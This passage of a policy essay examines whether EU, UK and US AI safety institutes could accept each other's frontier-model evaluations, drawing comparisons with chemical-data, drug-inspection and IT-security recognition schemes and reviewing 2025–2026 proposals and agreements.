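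An AISI test can probably count as the independent external evaluation that the Code normally requires. The Code's definition requires independence from the developer and doesn't exclude governments. The definition covers "a natural or legal person", and AISI isn't a legal person separate from the British state. The AI Office is unlikely to reject AISI for that reason, since the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose.

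CAISI could qualify on the same grounds. The definition concerns control by the developer, so White House pressure on CAISI's staff would not automatically disqualify it. A report softened on political orders would still be poor evidence, and the AI Office could give it little weight. The European Commission says its planned scoring system for evaluators would check whether they are free from the developer's influence, so it may not address political influence either.

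The test also has to meet the Code's standards for access, time and rigour, so a one-week AISI test might fall short even though AISI is well qualified. The requirement applies to each risk separately, so CAISI's work on hacking and biological weapons can't replace a test of whether the model manipulates people.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem. The Model Report has to include the evaluation methods and sample transcripts, but AISI keeps part of its method secret and may not let the developer store AISI's questions and the model's answers. The developer could be relying on a test it can't show to be rigorous. AISI could solve this by sending the samples and methods directly to the AI Office, or by letting the developer pass on a selection.

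A developer can include an institute's report in its Model Report even if the test doesn't satisfy the requirement for outside evaluation. CAISI's findings are harder to use because CAISI has stopped publishing them. The developer may have received them, but a confidentiality agreement or American secrecy law could prevent it from sending them to Brussels.

The developer must still run its own tests and decide whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate. If that assessment included AISI's hacking results and nothing relevant has changed, the developer has a good case for using them again.

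### Could the Commission rely on a foreign test?

The Commission may evaluate a model but doesn't have to, so it can rely on a foreign test when deciding what to test itself. If AISI has thoroughly tested a model's hacking ability, the AI Office can accept those measurements without an agreement with Britain and have its own specialists examine manipulation instead.

The Commission may not need AISI to send the results. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for information it needs to judge compliance, which could include what AISI told the company. AISI would probably dislike this. If developers had to hand over everything AISI told them, it might put less in writing, and the conversations that make voluntary testing useful could become less frank. The Commission would therefore be wiser to ask AISI first.

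The Commission can't substitute an AISI finding for its own evaluation when it wants to ask a developer to reduce risk under Article 93. It might meet this requirement by appointing AISI's specialists as its independent experts, because their test would then be a Commission evaluation under Article 92. The Commission would have to consider AISI's agreements with developers when judging the specialists' independence, but it could decide that agreements to test models don't compromise that independence.

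Divided loyalty may be the bigger problem, because experts owe the Commission confidentiality, including the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties. AISI staff who found a serious weakness in a model used by British hospitals might have to keep it from their own ministers until the Commission agreed to share it. AISI could hardly accept that, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what AISI could tell the UK government, or the Commission would have to appoint former AISI staff who no longer work for the government.

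### Foreign certifiers and general-purpose models

Under *Article 39* of the AI Act, a certifier established in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body in assessing high-risk AI systems. It must meet the same requirements as a European body or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127* connects this to the EU's commitments under world trade rules and urges the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements.

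The Act's rules on general-purpose models contain nothing similar. These models do not need a certificate to go on sale, so a foreign certifier would have none to issue.

One advantage of the gap is that a developer can hire an American evaluator without waiting for a treaty, as a foreign certifier of medical devices must. But the developer has no guarantee that the AI Office will accept the result. The Office could reassure developers without a new law by publishing guidance on which evaluators and tests it considers adequate, though it could later change that guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with it.

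The Commission can't treat an agreement with CAISI as compliance with Article 55, because such an agreement doesn't oblige the developer to reduce risks, report incidents or secure the model. Guidance couldn't establish equivalence, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act or conclude an international agreement that overrides part of it.

### What the US and UK could do with an EU evaluation

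AISI and CAISI don't issue licences, so a developer can't use an EU evaluation to get one from them, but the evaluation could still save both bodies work. If a Model Report shows that a model failed every easy hacking task, AISI might skip those and start with harder ones. The report's random transcripts would also help AISI judge whether the developer had made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities.

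The British and American governments could also act on an EU finding in ways that don't require a recognition agreement, such as changing their own use of the model or warning hospitals.

American state laws offer more scope for formal acceptance. Illinois requires developers to use an outside evaluator, so one evaluation might satisfy both Illinois and the Code if the evaluator met both sets of conditions. CSIS found that every framework it compared requires developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them, but that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any American state. A state could therefore accept much of the work a developer does for the EU, while the EU would have less reason to accept work done only for a state.

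Differences in detail can still make a general rule of equivalence unworkable. New York's law on frontier models gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's Code allows ten days for a death but only two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that followed either one alone could therefore report some incidents too late for the other.

### Chemicals, drug factories and secure IT products

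Governments have accepted each other's technical work for decades in other fields. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its system of Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemicals in 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical by the OECD's methods and follows the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, the other participating countries must accept the data. Those principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and stores its studies. Government inspectors check that laboratories follow them.

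Countries can still reach different conclusions about a chemical from the same data, so France can ban a pesticide that Japan allows. The system is therefore an example of reliance. The OECD, which runs the system, estimated in 2019 that its work on chemical safety saved governments and companies about €309 million a year. The system is a central part of that work.

A frontier model is harder to test than a chemical because it can change within weeks and its developer decides who gets access. Governments have not agreed on standard tests for dangerous AI capabilities. But the rules on laboratory practice would transfer fairly well to AI evaluation. Inspectors could check whether an evaluator keeps its transcripts, records changes to its prompts and reports failed runs, even while evaluators disagree about which test is best.

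The EU and the United States can each use the other's inspections of its domestic drug factories instead of sending their own inspectors. They signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but its part on medicines did not work until they revised it in 2017. Before accepting inspections by the EU's member states, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed their inspectorates, a process it finished in July 2019.

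Both sides kept the right to inspect factories themselves, and each still decides which medicines to approve. The agreement initially left out some products, such as vaccines. It mainly saves inspectors' time, which the regulators wanted to spend on factories in riskier places. That saving is harder to express in money than the OECD's.

The comparison with drug inspections fails mainly because the drug inspectors on both sides were regulators with similar rules to enforce. The AI Office enforces a law, while AISI and CAISI test by invitation and have no rules to enforce. The 21-year wait is also discouraging, though most of it came before the 2017 revision, after which the FDA finished its assessments in less than two years.

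The Common Criteria arrangement covers the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests a product against written security requirements, and a national body certifies the result. More than two dozen countries recognise the certificates, including some that issue none themselves. Members that issue certificates must let other members check their work. A manufacturer can therefore pay for one evaluation instead of several, although a reliable figure for the total saving is hard to find.

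Since 2014, the arrangement has mostly limited recognition to requirements that the members developed together and to fairly basic levels of testing. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds. These limits suggest that recognition could be difficult for frontier AI, where the most valuable tests are in-depth, specialised and closely connected with national security. Governments that accept each other's basic firewall tests may not accept each other's tests of whether a model can help someone make nerve agents.

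A Common Criteria certificate shows only that a particular version of a product met the stated requirements. AI authorities could similarly name the exact checkpoint and configuration that a result covers.

### Obstacles to acceptance

A foreign authority can accept AISI's and CAISI's measurements but not a verdict, because neither body passes or fails models. Suppose that, under a developer's risk framework, its model reaches a dangerous level once it completes a certain network attack in half of its attempts. The success rate AISI measured would help the AI Office decide whether the developer had applied the framework properly, although ten attempts could be too few to settle this.

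Secrecy limits what authorities can accept, because some government tests may draw on classified information. The EU has agreements with both the United States and Britain on protecting the classified information they exchange, which provide an official channel for sharing results. But the government that classified a result decides whether to release it. CAISI could write an unclassified version, for example reporting only that a model gave substantial help with one stage of making a weapon. The AI Office would then have to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence, which requires much more trust than reliance does.

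Authorities with different risk lists can accept each other's results one risk at a time. The American state bills that CSIS studied all cover cyberattacks and weapons, as the EU's list does, and most also share its coverage of loss of control. Governments may still disagree about how much danger is acceptable for a shared risk, which is a good reason to share measurements and let each authority draw its own conclusion.

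Models change quickly, so acceptance of an evaluation should end when the model changes in a relevant way. The Code already requires developers to tell the AI Office about changes that undermine their case for a model's safety, but AISI and CAISI may not hear about them. The Office could therefore learn that a foreign result is out of date before the institute that produced it does. An agreement should require the Office to tell that institute where the law permits.

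An authority that accepts another's results also accepts any mistakes in them. If three authorities each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all three missing it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them accepted the third's result instead of testing, the chance would be 20%. In practice the benefit of separate tests is smaller, because evaluators with similar methods tend to miss the same things. Authorities could keep part of that benefit by repeating a random sample of each other's tests.

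A developer might also look for the most lenient evaluator if every authority had to accept the result. The drug-factory agreement deals with this risk by requiring inspectorates to be assessed beforehand and letting each side carry out its own inspections. An AI agreement would need similar protection, including the right to stop accepting an institute's results if its work got worse or political interference was discovered.

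### The Oxford proposals for AISI and the AI Office

The most detailed plan for cooperation between AISI and the AI Office came from Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published in Oxford. They proposed that the two bodies choose a level of engagement for each task:

- **Collaboration:** they work on the same problem together, for example by testing a released model.
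- **Coordination:** they adapt their separate work to each other, for example by agreeing who tests which model.
- **Communication:** they share information without expecting the other to change its plans.
- **Separation:** they work alone because the task is too sensitive, their priorities differ, or cooperation would cost too much.

The brief treats mutual recognition of evaluation results as a form of collaboration, which it recommends mainly where sensitivity is low. That rules out much of the work on unreleased models and weapons. Recognition would work best for tests of released models, where the developer has fewer secrets to protect and an institute doesn't have to finish testing before a launch.

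Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI and the AI Office start with a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that normally creates no legal duties. The two bodies could set common ways of measuring and reporting performance, meet regularly to interpret results, and send researchers to work in each other's offices. AISI might lead on new methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office works on standard evaluation frameworks and their use in regulation. They single out AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as useful to the AI Office and to developers that need to show compliance.

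This division of work made sense in March 2025, when AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. But it would have left the EU heavily dependent on Britain. The brief partly guards against this by recommending that the two bodies sometimes interpret the same results separately when the methods are uncertain. They could also agree on how to measure a risk while setting different limits for it.

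The brief doesn't explain what legal effect mutual recognition would have, and calls for others to work out the details. AISI makes no decision that an EU result could replace, so the main practical benefit would be less testing. For the AI Office, recognition would in practice mean reliance unless EU law changed.

### OpenAI's proposal to California

In August 2025, OpenAI asked for something close to equivalence in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It proposed that California treat a developer as meeting state requirements for frontier models if the developer had signed the EU's Code or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have benefited immediately.

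The part about the EU has some merit, because the Code demands more than California does in most respects. But a developer that signs the Code only promises to follow it. California would also need evidence that the developer kept the promise, and the AI Office might be unable to share that evidence. The part about CAISI is much weaker, because an agreement to let CAISI test a model doesn't require the developer to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state.

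California adopted only a narrow version of the idea. Its law, which Newsom signed that September, lets a state agency designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. This is a better model for equivalence between governments because it compares one duty at a time, based on what the other government's rule requires.

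### The talks of 2026

Britain made two relevant agreements in the autumn of 2026, neither with the EU. In October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would share good evaluation practice and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. The fuller statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* mentions common standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This recognition applies to practices and doesn't commit either country to accept the other's test results.

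Britain and Canada can also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. No EU country is a member, so the AI Office could not simply join.

In November, ministers from Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. They also wanted different countries' AI governance to work together better. Norway is outside the EU but follows many of its market rules through the European Economic Area, so it could be a useful place to try common methods.

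A limited search found no report that the EU and Britain held talks in 2026 on accepting each other's evaluations, though they may have done so privately. It is also unclear whether the EU and the United States discussed the subject. Their earlier contacts on testing included "technical dialogues" between the AI Office and CAISI's predecessor. Thurnherr and colleagues contrast these dialogues with the much closer partnership between the British and American institutes.

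An EU-US agreement would face political resistance. CAISI's mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and its leaders might see a deal that helped the AI Office enforce EU law as contrary to that mandate. But they might welcome a deal that spared American developers a second test. The EU would have to explain why it trusted an institute that no longer publishes its findings.

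Britain looks like an easier partner, but its access to American models depends on the US government as well as on the developers. After the White House reversed its request to withhold new models from AISI, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was confident that testing would continue, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An AI Office that relied on AISI for such tests would need a plan in case AISI lost access to the models.
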